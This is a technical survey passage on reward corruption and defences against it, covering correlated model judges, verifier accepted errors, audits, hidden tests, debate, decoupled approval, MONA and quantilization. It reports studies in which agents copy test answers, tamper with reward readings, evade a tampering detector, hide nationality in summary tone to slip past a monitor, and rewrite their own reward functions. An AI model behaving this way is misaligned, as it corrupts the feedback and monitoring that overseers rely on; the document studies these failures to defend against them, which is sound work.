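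Averaging over more judges reduces their individual errors but not the error they share. The shared error doesn't affect how much they disagree, so judges can agree closely and all be wrong. If the errors of any two judges have correlation c, J judges are equivalent to only J/(1 + (J − 1)c) independent ones. With c = 0.5, three judges are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, ten to 1.8, and no number to more than 2.

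The correlation between judges' errors is hard to measure. If every judge gives an output 0.9, its quality may be 0.9, or it may be 0.4 and every judge may overrate it by 0.5. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores can distinguish these cases without an outside measure of quality or a further assumption.

Researchers often check a group of judges against a stronger judge, but the stronger judge's random errors then look exactly like an error shared by the whole group. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside measures whose errors are independent. Their method computes the judges' errors against each measure, then takes the covariance between the two sets of errors, which cancels the measures' own errors. They consider this most credible when the two measures work differently, as an exact verifier and a separate model judge do.

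### What a verifier's own record cannot show

A single verifier's record has the same limitation. Moya and colleagues study a fixed verifier that accepts every right output but also some wrong ones, the *accepted errors*. Let a be the share of the model's outputs that the verifier accepts, which is also the average reward, and let h be the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The share of all outputs that are right is then a(1 − h). If a′ and h′ are the rates at which a and h change, this share changes at the rate

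(1 − h)a′ − ah′.

Correctness therefore falls whenever ah′ is greater than (1 − h)a′. For example, suppose a = 0.6 and h = 0.3, and a little training raises a by 1 percentage point and h by 2. The extra acceptance adds about 0.7 points of correctness, but the larger share of errors removes about 1.2. Moya and colleagues analyse an idealised form of training that always moves in the direction that raises reward fastest. Under such training, reward is rising whenever correctness is falling.

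Since the verifier rewards right outputs and accepted errors equally, whether h grows depends on how the model's parameters connect them. Let s_C, s_E and s_R be the directions in parameter space that most quickly raise the log-probability of correct outputs, accepted errors and rejected outputs. The error share h grows exactly when

(s_E − s_C) · (s_C − s_R) + h|s_E − s_C|² > 0.

Moya and colleagues call the term containing h *hack bias*. It is never negative, because training rewards and so reinforces the accepted errors the model already produces. The other term, *leakage*, is positive if the changes that favour right outputs over rejected ones favour accepted errors even more.

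In the simplest case, the model chooses among three outputs, one of each kind, and has a separate parameter for each. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2h, so the error share grows if it starts above one half and shrinks if it starts below.

Moya and colleagues also tested an artificial problem with eight prompts, in which outputs share parameters. When 10 percent of the accepted outputs were wrong at the start, correctness rose throughout the run. At 30 percent it rose and then fell, and at 50 percent it fell from the beginning. Changing only the features of the *rejected* outputs could make the fall start earlier or prevent it, so an audit of the accepted outputs alone may not predict how training will affect correctness.

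A designer can't check the growth condition without knowing which accepted outputs are wrong. Moya and colleagues prove three limits on how well the training record can substitute for that knowledge, even if the record contains every prompt, output, verdict and parameter.

Nobody can tell from the record alone whether any accepted outputs are wrong. Suppose training starts with the same model and the same random choices in two worlds, one where every accepted output is right and one where some are wrong. In both, the model gets the same prompt, writes the same output, receives the same verdict and makes the same update. Each later step matches for the same reason, so the complete records are identical. An alarm that uses only the record therefore goes off in both worlds or in neither, and its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

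Knowing that some accepted outputs are wrong does not help to identify which ones. For any division of the accepted outputs into right and wrong, swapping the labels leaves the verdicts unchanged, and therefore the record too. Any prediction a monitor makes from this record about a particular output is correct under one labelling and incorrect under the other, so the monitor's chance of error is at least one half under at least one of them.

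No training rule that uses only the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also reducing correct outputs. The rule makes the same update under both labellings, so if the update makes accepted errors rarer under one, it makes correct outputs rarer under the other. This limit applies to penalties for moving away from the original model and to the gradient penalty of Ackermann and colleagues, although both may still work on particular tasks.

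Swapping the labels plays the same role here as the mirror environment in the 2017 impossibility theorem, and in both cases a little knowledge is enough to avoid the result. Someone who knows that an opening brace cannot answer a mathematics problem can rule out some labellings, and a monitor that uses this knowledge may work well.

### Training with audited labels

An audit reveals whether an accepted output is really right. The obvious way to use audits is to lower the probability of the errors they find. But right and wrong outputs share parameters, so this can make right outputs rarer too. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the correction that would change acceptance. If g is the gradient of the acceptance probability and e is the gradient of the probability of audited errors, their *projected audit correction* subtracts a multiple of

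e − (g·e / g·g) g

from the usual update.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the probability of right outputs has gradient (2, 0), and the probability of accepted errors has gradient e = (1, 1). The probability of acceptance then has gradient g = (3, 1). Subtracting e lowers the probabilities of right outputs and accepted errors by 2 each (in units of a very small step). The formula instead gives (1, 1) − 0.4 × (3, 1) = (−0.2, 0.6). Subtracting this lowers the probability of accepted errors by 0.4 and raises that of right outputs by 0.4.

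The theorem behind the method assumes that the audits cover every accepted error the model produces. If the correction also outweighs the effect of the verifier's reward, accepted errors become rarer and correct outputs more common. When auditors can check only a random sample, they can give more weight to each error they find, counting it four times if they audit one output in four. The weighted estimate is correct on average if every accepted output has some chance of being audited, but it becomes noisy when audits are rare.

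To test the method, Moya and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to turn six digits into twelve by a given rule. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so the verifier accepted a copied hint even though it was wrong. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on demonstrations of right answers, copied hints and rejected answers. The table gives percentages of test outputs after 20 rounds of training, averaged over five runs.

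| Training | Accepted | Right | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| Verifier only | 99.4 | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| Simple correction, all accepted outputs audited | 99.7 | 98.4 | 1.2 |
| Projected correction, all accepted outputs audited | 98.9 | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| Simple correction, a quarter audited | 99.5 | 96.1 | 3.4 |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5 | 95.2 | 4.4 |

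With a quarter of accepted outputs audited, the projected correction needed an average of only 72 labels per run. Under full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts after the first five rounds was 85.0 percent with projection and 65.6 percent without it, but projection gave no advantage by the end.

The simple correction probably works so well because subtracting the gradient of accepted errors from the gradient of acceptance leaves the gradient of correctness, so the model trains on something close to the true reward. The experiment is good evidence that a few dozen labels can help a lot on a small task with one obvious exploit and an auditor who is never wrong. A sample of 72 could easily miss an exploit that is still rare.

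### Hidden tests and model judges

For code, designers can replace a human auditor with tests the agent has never seen or with a language model that reads the solution. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared the two on 154 hard programming problems. Each agent could read and edit the test file, so it could cheat by copying the expected answers into its program or by changing the tests. Gabor and colleagues hid 30 percent of each problem's tests from the agent, up to a maximum of ten.

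Three commercial coding agents produced 14 solutions that passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were reward hacks and three were heuristics that worked only on some inputs. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case, so this kind of failure doesn't always indicate cheating.

Hidden tests also missed some faulty solutions. In three cases, a heuristic from Claude Code passed the hidden tests as well as the visible ones because the whole test set covered the problem poorly. Hidden tests drawn at random from the same set are a good check against memorised answers, but they can't catch errors that the full set doesn't test for.

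Model judges did better. On problems with clear specifications, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no known errors, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest solution. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because only 12 of the 308 submissions compared were true cases of reward hacking, and the rates reported for the two agents imply that only about four of those were on clearly specified problems. A judge that misses half of all hacks would still catch all four one time in sixteen. People also mainly reviewed solutions that some automatic method had flagged, so a hack that every method missed would probably not appear in the counts.

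Across all the problems, GPT-5 missed 2 of the 12 hacks and wrongly flagged about 1 percent of the other submissions. Gabor and colleagues note that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found the same miss rate on more complex tasks but a false alarm rate of 4.6 percent. They also cite *ImpossibleBench*, in which judges did much worse on large software projects than on short contest problems. Hidden tests cost less to run than judges and are less vulnerable to text written to manipulate a judge. Because hidden tests and judges fail for different reasons, combining them works better than combining two similar judges.

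Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using a model judge as a second check in a training run with more than 100 million attempts at tasks. On software and terminal tasks, the judge examined the final code of attempts that had passed the tests. If it flagged reward hacking, the attempt received the same reward as a failure of equal length. Reflection updated the judge's instructions during the run as the model found new hacks. It also monitored the model's written reasoning for signs of intent to cheat, but didn't train directly against what it found.

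Checking only the accepted outputs makes sense because a rejected attempt earns nothing for correctness. But any hacks the judge misses still earn full reward. If 50 of 1,000 passing attempts are hacks, a judge with GPT-5's error rates from *EvilGenie* would remove about 42 of them, along with 9 or 10 honest solutions, and miss the other 8 or so. Training can make the kinds of hacks it misses more common, and the error rates from *EvilGenie* don't reflect this because its agents had not trained against the judges.

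Reflection also tried to remove exploitable tasks before training. It had an adversarial agent attempt to get full reward for wrong or incomplete solutions to terminal tasks, and discarded every task where the agent succeeded. This leaves fewer errors for the judge to catch, although a model may still find exploits that the adversarial agent missed.

### Debate as a source of reward

A judge may overlook a mistake that it would recognise if someone pointed it out, and debate gives a critic an incentive to do so. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model wrote a solution and then, in a separate role, a critique of it. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes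 favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The correct answers were used only to measure the results.

When the judge saw solutions without critiques, the reward kept rising while the judge's verdicts became less accurate and the model solved fewer problems. With debate, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6 percent without debate, 74.7 percent with debate and 77.3 percent with training on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy held up after the peak, because designers without correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

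The solver in the debate runs also learned more slowly. Its learning rate was a quarter as high, to keep training stable with two roles, and only about half of each batch trained it to write solutions. Slower learning might explain part of the delay before the judge's accuracy declined.

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also keep the critic from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think that without some such restriction, debate training probably leads to exploitation of the judge by default. They also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

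In debate, the critic and the solver are the same model, so they probably miss many of the same errors, and the judge alone determines the reward. The critic therefore does not add an independent vote, but unlike the solver, it has an incentive to use the model's ability to find the solver's mistakes. This should help most with errors that the model can recognise and explain to a weaker judge. Errors that neither the critic nor the judge can see will not appear in the training record.

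### When the sources disagree

A second source also requires a rule for settling conflicts. Beam's judge has a veto over the tests. Groups of reward models usually take the average or the lowest score, or subtract a penalty for disagreement. Suppose one output scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and another scores 0.65 from all three models. The first has the higher average, 0.7 to 0.65, but the second has the higher lowest score, 0.65 to 0.3. Taking the lowest score is the better rule if the 0.3 correctly reflects an exploit, but it rejects the better output if the 0.3 is a mistake.

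Letting any one judge veto an output also rejects more correct outputs than a majority vote does. If three independent judges each err 10 percent of the time, the veto lets through only 0.1 percent of wrong outputs but rejects 27 percent of correct ones. If the judges' errors coincide, both rates are 10 percent and the veto gives no more protection than a single judge. Reflection used a veto rule with three model calls to filter training tasks, where losing a good task does little harm.

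Krasheninnikov and colleagues would keep conflicting rewards open as possibilities instead of choosing a rule in advance, and the assistant in their example asks Alice before booking her flight. In language-model training, the closest equivalent to asking is sending the disputed output to an auditor. Auditing disputed outputs is sensible, but they should not be the only outputs audited. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing outputs to label by how much a group of reward models disagreed worked no better than choosing them at random. Disagreement also can't reveal an error that all the sources share, so some audits must cover outputs on which the sources agree.

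## When the agent's actions can change the feedback

An audit or a second judge is useful only if the agent can't change the verdict. For example, a coding agent that can edit its judge's instructions could make the judge accept anything. The 2017 model has a fixed corruption function, so it can allow for this only by counting many more states as corrupt, often too many for cross-checking to work.

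Agents can also influence the people who give them feedback. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an automated personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. The assistant might get the user hooked on games, because this makes the user's preferences easier to predict and satisfy, which raises its ratings. The user might well have objected if asked beforehand.

In the *corrupt feedback MDP*, the agent can ask a supervisor questions. In state s, the agent takes an action a and submits a query k. The supervisor has an honest answer, but the action moves the world to a new state s′, and the feedback the agent receives can depend on both s′ and the honest answer. An ordinary agent always asks about the action it has just taken, so k = a. If that action tampers with the feedback, the agent never gets an honest answer about it.

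### Taking one action and asking about another

The decoupled approval method of Uesato and colleagues separates the two choices. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It samples an action a from its current policy and takes it.
2. It samples a second action k from the same policy, independently of the first, and asks the supervisor how good k would be in state s.
3. It makes k more or less likely according to the answer, and learns nothing directly about a.

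These queries concern other actions in the current state, rather than other states as in the decoupled feedback of Everitt and colleagues. The supervisor answers with an *approval* score, which covers both the immediate and long-term consequences of an action. The agent therefore only has to choose the action with the highest approval at each step, without adding up future rewards.

A supervisor could also prevent tampering by scoring every action before the agent takes it, since an action cannot corrupt a score that already exists. But the agent would have to wait for a score at every step, whereas decoupling lets it act immediately. Tampering may still raise the score the agent receives, but the higher score goes to whichever action the agent happened to ask about.

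### Why the corruption cancels

Uesato and colleagues apply the idea to policy gradients, a family of algorithms that adjust the policy's parameters directly. Let F(s, k) be the supervisor's honest approval of action k in state s. The gradient ∇log π(k | s) is the direction in parameter space that increases the probability of k fastest. Each update moves the parameters in this direction by an amount proportional to the reading.

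Suppose the new state s′ adds some amount b(s′) to the reading, whatever the query was. The average update is then proportional to

E[F(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[b(s′)] × E[∇log π(k | s)].

The second term splits into a product because s′ depends on a, and the agent sampled a and k independently. Its last factor is always zero:

E[∇log π(k | s)] = Σ π(k | s) ∇log π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0,

where the sums run over all actions k. The probabilities always add up to 1, so making some actions more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount. The corruption therefore disappears, and the average update is exactly what honest answers would produce.

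In ordinary training, k and a are the same action, so the size of the corruption depends on the action that the update reinforces. The expectation therefore doesn't factor, and the corruption doesn't cancel.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent can either work, which has an approval of 1, or tamper, which has an approval of 0 but makes any answer read 10. Let x be the probability that it tampers, and let its policy have one parameter, the log-odds of working, so that a positive update makes working more likely. The gradient ∇log π is then x for working and −(1 − x) for tampering.

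With honest answers, the average update would be

(1 − x) × 1 × x − x × 0 × (1 − x) = x(1 − x).

An ordinary agent instead gets a reading of 10 whenever it tampers:

(1 − x) × 1 × x − x × 10 × (1 − x) = −9x(1 − x).

This is nine times as large as the honest update and points towards tampering. Under decoupled approval, there are four cases.

| Action taken | Action asked about | Probability | Reading | Contribution to the average update |
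|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | (1 − x)² | 1 | x(1 − x)² |
| Work | Tamper | x(1 − x) | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | x(1 − x) | 10 | 10x²(1 − x) |
| Tamper | Tamper | x² | 10 | −10x²(1 − x) |

The last two rows cancel, which leaves x(1 − x)². This is the honest update multiplied by 1 − x, the probability of not tampering, so overwriting the answers slows learning but never reverses it.

| Chance of tampering | Honest answers | Ordinary update | Decoupled update |
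|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | −0.81 | 0.081 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −2.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | −0.81 | 0.009 |

An agent that already tampers most of the time may take a long time to recover. At x = 0.9, the readings of 10 cancel only on average, and individual updates vary so much that the agent needs about 100,000 steps before the average update is distinguishable from the noise. Subtracting the average reading first, as many algorithms do, reduces this to roughly 8,000 steps. If the tampering is permanent, so that every later answer gets a reading of 10, the agent receives no more information and stops learning.

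### Which corruption the theorem covers

Uesato and colleagues prove their result for *additive, query-independent* corruption. Each new state may add its own amount to the reading, but the amount must be the same for every query, as with a button that adds 10 to the score. If tampering adds 10 in the example, the answers after tampering are 11 for working and 10 for tampering. They still differ by 1, as honest answers do, so the average update is the full x(1 − x).

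The theorem does not cover overwriting, which replaces the uncorrupted answer with a false reading instead of adding to it. The cancellation above still works because the false reading is the same for every query.

The method can fail when the corruption depends on the query. Uesato and colleagues give the case of *self-aggrandizing* actions, which raise the approval the agent observes only when it asks about those same actions. Suppose tampering persuades the supervisor that tampering deserves a 10 but leaves the supervisor's opinion of working at 1. The average decoupled update is then

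x(1 − x)(1 − 10x).

In this example, the agent learns to work if it tampers less than 10 percent of the time and learns to tamper if it does so more often. Uesato and colleagues suspect that weaker guarantees may hold when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, and the example supports that view. But whether such actions are rare depends on how the agent behaves before training starts, which decoupling doesn't control.

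Decoupling also needs care in Q-learning, even with additive corruption. In a test with two actions much like those above, the obvious version usually learned to tamper because the policy changes during training. While the policy favours tampering, the agent both tampers more and asks about tampering more, so questions about tampering tend to coincide with inflated readings.

The remedy is to divide each update by the probability of asking that question, so that rare questions count for more. The corrected version favoured the right action more than 80 percent of the time in 98 of 100 runs with random starting values. The uncorrected version did so in 15 runs, and Q-learning on approval without decoupling did so in none.

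### Experiments in a world with movable feedback

Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a simulated 3D world in which physical objects carry the feedback. The agent reads the current score from the distance between two blocks, which it can push or throw like any other object. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, while moving the other corrupts all later readings.

Uesato and colleagues used this world for a task called Unlock Door. Small apples in a large room are worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best strategy is to gather the small apples first. They counted an episode as tampering if the reading was ever wrong by more than 10.

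The approval scores came from a neural network from an agent that had learned the task with secure access to the true rewards. The network had no special penalty for tampering, so the experiment tests whether the method works when the supervisor doesn't recognize tampering.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
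| Approval without decoupling, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval without decoupling, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure access to true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 percent is probably the rate of accidental collisions. The decoupled policy-gradient agent matched that rate.

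Much of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning came from approval rather than decoupling. Agents that learned from approval without decoupling had no reason to prepare for future tampering, so they did not seek out the blocks, but they did tamper when the blocks lay on their way to the apples. Decoupling removed most of this tampering but added little to the policy-gradient agent's return. The results are averages of only two training runs per agent, though tampering rates generally varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs.

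The detector was a network trained on labelled examples of tampering. It lowered the agent's reward according to the estimated probability of tampering and ended the episode if that probability exceeded 0.5. When tested on a new standard agent, it caught every episode with tampering. But like the verifier that accepted gibberish, it became unreliable once an agent trained against it. That agent learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time. In 46 percent of episodes, it tampered without the detector ending the episode.

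Decoupling made little difference in a second task, where the agent had to collect some objects and avoid others. The supervisor had learned to penalize tampering. Approval agents tampered in 1 percent of episodes without decoupling and in 1 to 3 percent with it, while standard reinforcement learning agents tampered in 68 percent. Decoupling mattered much more in 1,000 small random environments with large corruptions. The decoupled policy-gradient agent achieved at least 80 percent of the supervisor's true return in all of them, while the version without decoupling did so in only 35 percent.

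### What decoupling costs

The supervisor has to know the task well enough to judge the long-term value of each action. In the experiments, this knowledge came from a network already trained on the task, but no such network would exist for a new task. Human supervisors would also find some actions hard to judge, such as a robot's individual motor commands. Decoupling makes this harder because supervisors often have to evaluate an action the agent did not take, so they cannot see its results.

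The method also needs many human judgements. A game scores every action automatically, but a decoupled agent needs a judgement about a separate action at each step. The agents in Unlock Door trained for about 100 million steps, far more than any person could judge. The number might come down considerably, since Uesato and colleagues point to earlier approval methods that learned a simple Atari game from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, but those methods did not use decoupling.

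### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Later research has kept approval feedback but mostly dropped the second query. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) combines *myopic optimization*, which trains each action only on its immediate reward, with *non-myopic approval*, an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later. The agent gets feedback on the action it takes, much like the approval agents without decoupling in Unlock Door.

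MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an early action sets up a later reward. Ordinary training reinforces the early action because the later reward counts towards its return, but in MONA the later reward does not affect the update for the early action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has an incentive to control its current state, reward and approval, but not any later ones. The agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, made the same point in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2025). He gave an agent tampering with its own reward signal as an example of the longer plans that MONA is meant to prevent.

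Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on two tasks with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned reward when the program passed those tests. Another model checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that almost any program would pass. With MONA, the observed reward was lower, but the programs did better on a hidden set of good tests.

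In the second task, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. For a Welsh applicant with almost no money left after expenses, it described the finances favourably. When the experimenters changed only the nationality to English, it warned of "very little disposable income". A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the summaries. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and its score was about the highest possible without that information.

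These are good demonstrations that the same feedback can teach different behaviour depending on how far back training carries rewards. But both tasks had only two steps, and the experimenters designed them so that hacking would earn more reward.

MONA can't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that hard-coded the expected output for each test. A designer can make the steps smaller, but the overseer then has more of them to judge. MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that expert players at first took for a mistake. They think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

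### Where the approval comes from

The approval must not depend on what happens after the action, because outcomes would bring back the rewards that myopic training removed. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in the loan task by replacing the overseer's judgement with a simulation, in which a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision from the summary and the result served as approval. The model again learned to hide the nationality in its tone, and the frozen copy responded to that signal. A prediction might fail in the same way if the predictor is too good. For instance, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high reward, without pointing out that the designers would object.

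A learned overseer brings back the problem of imperfect judgement. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can earn reward for two by blocking a camera. In the data released with MONA, the agent used this hack 91.5 percent of the time after ordinary training and never after MONA with perfect approval. Heath replaced the perfect approval with simple classifiers trained on examples. The best run had no hacking, but the agent did what the designers wanted only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under perfect approval. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack. The run also lasted only 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original, so it provides little evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

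### Decoupling and language models

Language models can tamper with their rewards, at least under artificial conditions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. In less than 1 percent of cases, the models went on to rewrite their own reward functions, which they hadn't been trained to do. Further training against gaming didn't eliminate this behavior.

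No one appears to have published a test of decoupled approval on a language model. Farquhar and colleagues describe their frozen-copy experiment as conceptually related, but the model in that experiment learned from scores for the summary it had just written. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a second, independent query would perform.

A coding agent would be a natural setting for testing this method. At each step, the agent could propose two commands, run one and have a judge score the other. If the command it runs changes the judge's instructions so that every command gets full marks, those marks go to whichever command the judge scores next, and their effects cancel on average. If the new instructions give full marks only to commands that change the instructions, the corruption depends on which command is scored, and the guarantee no longer holds.

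Decoupling would help much less with a model that writes a single answer and gets a score for it. The verifier that accepted an opening brace did so because of the answer's text, not because of anything the model had done beforehand. If the model submits one answer and gets feedback on another, the verifier still scores the second answer from its text. A brace would get full marks whenever it was the answer being scored, and training would reinforce it just as before.

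## One source only: quantilization as a hedge

Votes, audits and decoupled approval all need information beyond the reading an agent gets in its current state. Without such information, designers can still limit how hard the agent pursues high readings. A maximiser always picks the option with the highest reading, so an inflated reading does the most damage when it is the highest. An agent that chooses at random among several options with high readings will pick the inflated one only some of the time.

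### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed quantilization in a 2016 paper, *Quantilizers*. A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution* over options that the designers trust, such as how often a person would choose each one. It ranks the options by expected reward, keeps the top fraction p of the distribution, and samples from that part in the original proportions. With p = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as p approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser.

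Let B(a) be the probability of option a under the base and P(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding everything outside the top fraction p multiplies the probability of what remains by 1/p, so for every option

P(a) ≤ B(a)/p.

Now let c(a) be the harm that option a does and the reward fails to measure. Nobody needs to know c, as long as it is never negative. Then

expected harm = Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/p) Σ B(a)c(a) = (1/p) × expected harm of the base.

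Suppose a person would choose each of 1,000 plans equally often. Only one plan is harmful. It does 1,000 units of harm, and it has the highest measured reward because the reward doesn't count the harm. The person's expected harm is 1 unit, and the maximiser's is 1,000. A quantilizer with p = 0.1 samples from the 100 plans with the highest measured reward, so its expected harm is 10, which is exactly the limit.

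No other method with the same guarantee gets a higher measured reward. If a method chose some option with probability above B(a)/p, all the harm might lie in that option, and the guarantee would fail. Every method with the guarantee must therefore keep each option's probability at or below B(a)/p. Within those limits, a method gets the most reward by giving each option its maximum probability, starting with the highest-ranked, until the probabilities add up to 1, as quantilization does.

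MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement of Taylor's work, also considers an old objection that an agent that accepts "good enough" results might build a maximiser to get them, since maximising is a very effective way to do so. A quantilizer has some protection against this, because it will rarely hand the task to a maximiser if doing so is rare in the base distribution.

### How large should p be?

A smaller p raises the measured reward and weakens the limit on harm. Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, treats this as a trade-off. If the base's expected hidden harm is at most k, a quantilizer can guarantee a true value of

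average measured reward in the top fraction p − k/p.

Suppose the measured rewards under the base are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and k = 0.005.

| p | Average measured reward | Largest possible expected harm | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.495 |

The best choice here is p = √(2k) = 0.1. Choosing from the top 1 percent gives no better a guarantee than imitation. When k is 0.5 or more, imitation is best.

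The designers therefore need an estimate of k, and they need the hidden effects to be harmful or neutral. Carey points out that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only imitation has any guarantee. For example, ordinary actions might do a great deal of unseen harm and an equal amount of unseen good, which cancel out under the base distribution. A quantilizer with p = 0.1 could do ten times the harm and none of the good. If the hidden loss can never exceed a known amount, a maximiser also has a guarantee, which may be better than the quantilizer's.

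MIRI mentions repeated decisions as another weakness. An agent that picks from the top tenth at each of two independent decisions is picking from 1 percent of the pairs in the base distribution. Harm that depends on the combination can become 100 times as likely, and after six decisions the factor can reach a million. The agent could keep the factor at ten by treating the whole sequence as one option, but it would have to rank entire sequences.

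The base distribution also limits how good the result can be. GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design someone could build.

### Sampling states by their readings

Everitt and colleagues adapted the idea to corrupt rewards. Their agent needs no record of human choices. It wanders at random until it has visited every state at least once, picks one state uniformly at random among those with a reading of at least δ, goes there and stays. (If the readings are noisy as well, it first revisits each state until it has a good estimate of the average.)

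In effect, the base distribution is now uniform over the states, and the harm to limit is the chance of ending up in a corrupt state. Let S^δ be the set of states whose observed reward is at least δ. At most q of these are corrupt, so the agent picks a corrupt state with probability at most q/|S^δ|. This is Taylor's bound again, because the base distribution picks a corrupt state with probability at most q/|S| and the agent samples from a fraction p = |S^δ|/|S| of the states.

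An uncorrupted state in this set has a true reward of at least δ, and a corrupt one may be worth 0. The agent's expected true reward per step is therefore at least

δ(1 − q/|S^δ|).

This is useful only if many states pass the threshold. Here the proof uses Assumption 14, under which high rewards are plentiful. If all states count as risky, at least (1 − δ)|S| of them have a true reward of δ or more. Putting this number in place of |S^δ|, and remembering that no policy can earn more than 1 per step, gives

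long-run regret per step ≤ 1 − δ(1 − q/((1 − δ)|S|)).

One step in this argument is not fully rigorous. The assumption counts states by true reward, but the agent selects them by observed reward, so it leaves out good states whose observed reward is too low. Each of these states counts as one of the q permitted errors, so fewer states can have inflated rewards, and the bound still holds.

To find the best threshold, let f = q/|S| be the largest share of states that may be corrupt, and let u = 1 − δ. The guaranteed reward is then

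(1 − u)(1 − f/u) = 1 + f − u − f/u.

Raising u by a little costs the same amount directly and gains f/u² times as much from the last term. The two balance when u = √f, which gives Theorem 23:

best δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

| Share of states that may be corrupt | Best threshold δ | Guaranteed true reward | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
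| 1% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

Under the same assumptions, the two Bayesian agents could have a regret close to 1, so the quantilizer's bound is a large improvement when errors are rare. But because the bound depends on a square root, designers in that case must cut the share of corrupt states to about a quarter of its original value to halve the bound.

When more than about 8.6 percent of states are corrupted, the bound is worse than the one for an agent that ignores its reward readings and chooses a state at random. If high rewards are plentiful, the average true reward over all states is at least one half, so the random agent's regret is at most 0.5. The quantilizing agent doesn't necessarily do worse than the random one, because its bound is calculated as if every uncorrupted state had a reward of only δ, and most have higher rewards.

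In the six-state example, where the readings ran from 1/6 to 1 and two states might be corrupt, the regret can be well below the theorem's bound of 0.82. The best threshold is 0.42, so the agent picks from the top four states. If states 1 and 6 are swapped, these four are worth 13/24 on average, and the regret is 0.46. Both Bayesian agents had a regret of 0.83.

Setting δ requires an estimate of q, and underestimating q is worse than overestimating it. Suppose the designers allow for 4 percent corruption and set δ = 0.8, but the real figure is 0.1 percent. The bound is then 0.20, instead of the 0.06 that a correct estimate would have given. If they allow for 0.1 percent and the real figure is 4 percent, the bound is above 1, which guarantees nothing.

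### Why choosing at random helps

In the five-room house, a threshold of 0.6 leaves the robot with the living room, the kitchen and the shower. Their true rewards are 0.6, 0.8 and 0, so the robot earns 0.47 per step on average, while a maximiser earns 0. Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8 would give 0.45 and 0.40. The theorem's threshold for one corrupt room in five is 0.55, which selects the same three rooms as 0.6, although the theorem doesn't strictly apply to a house with a worthless room.

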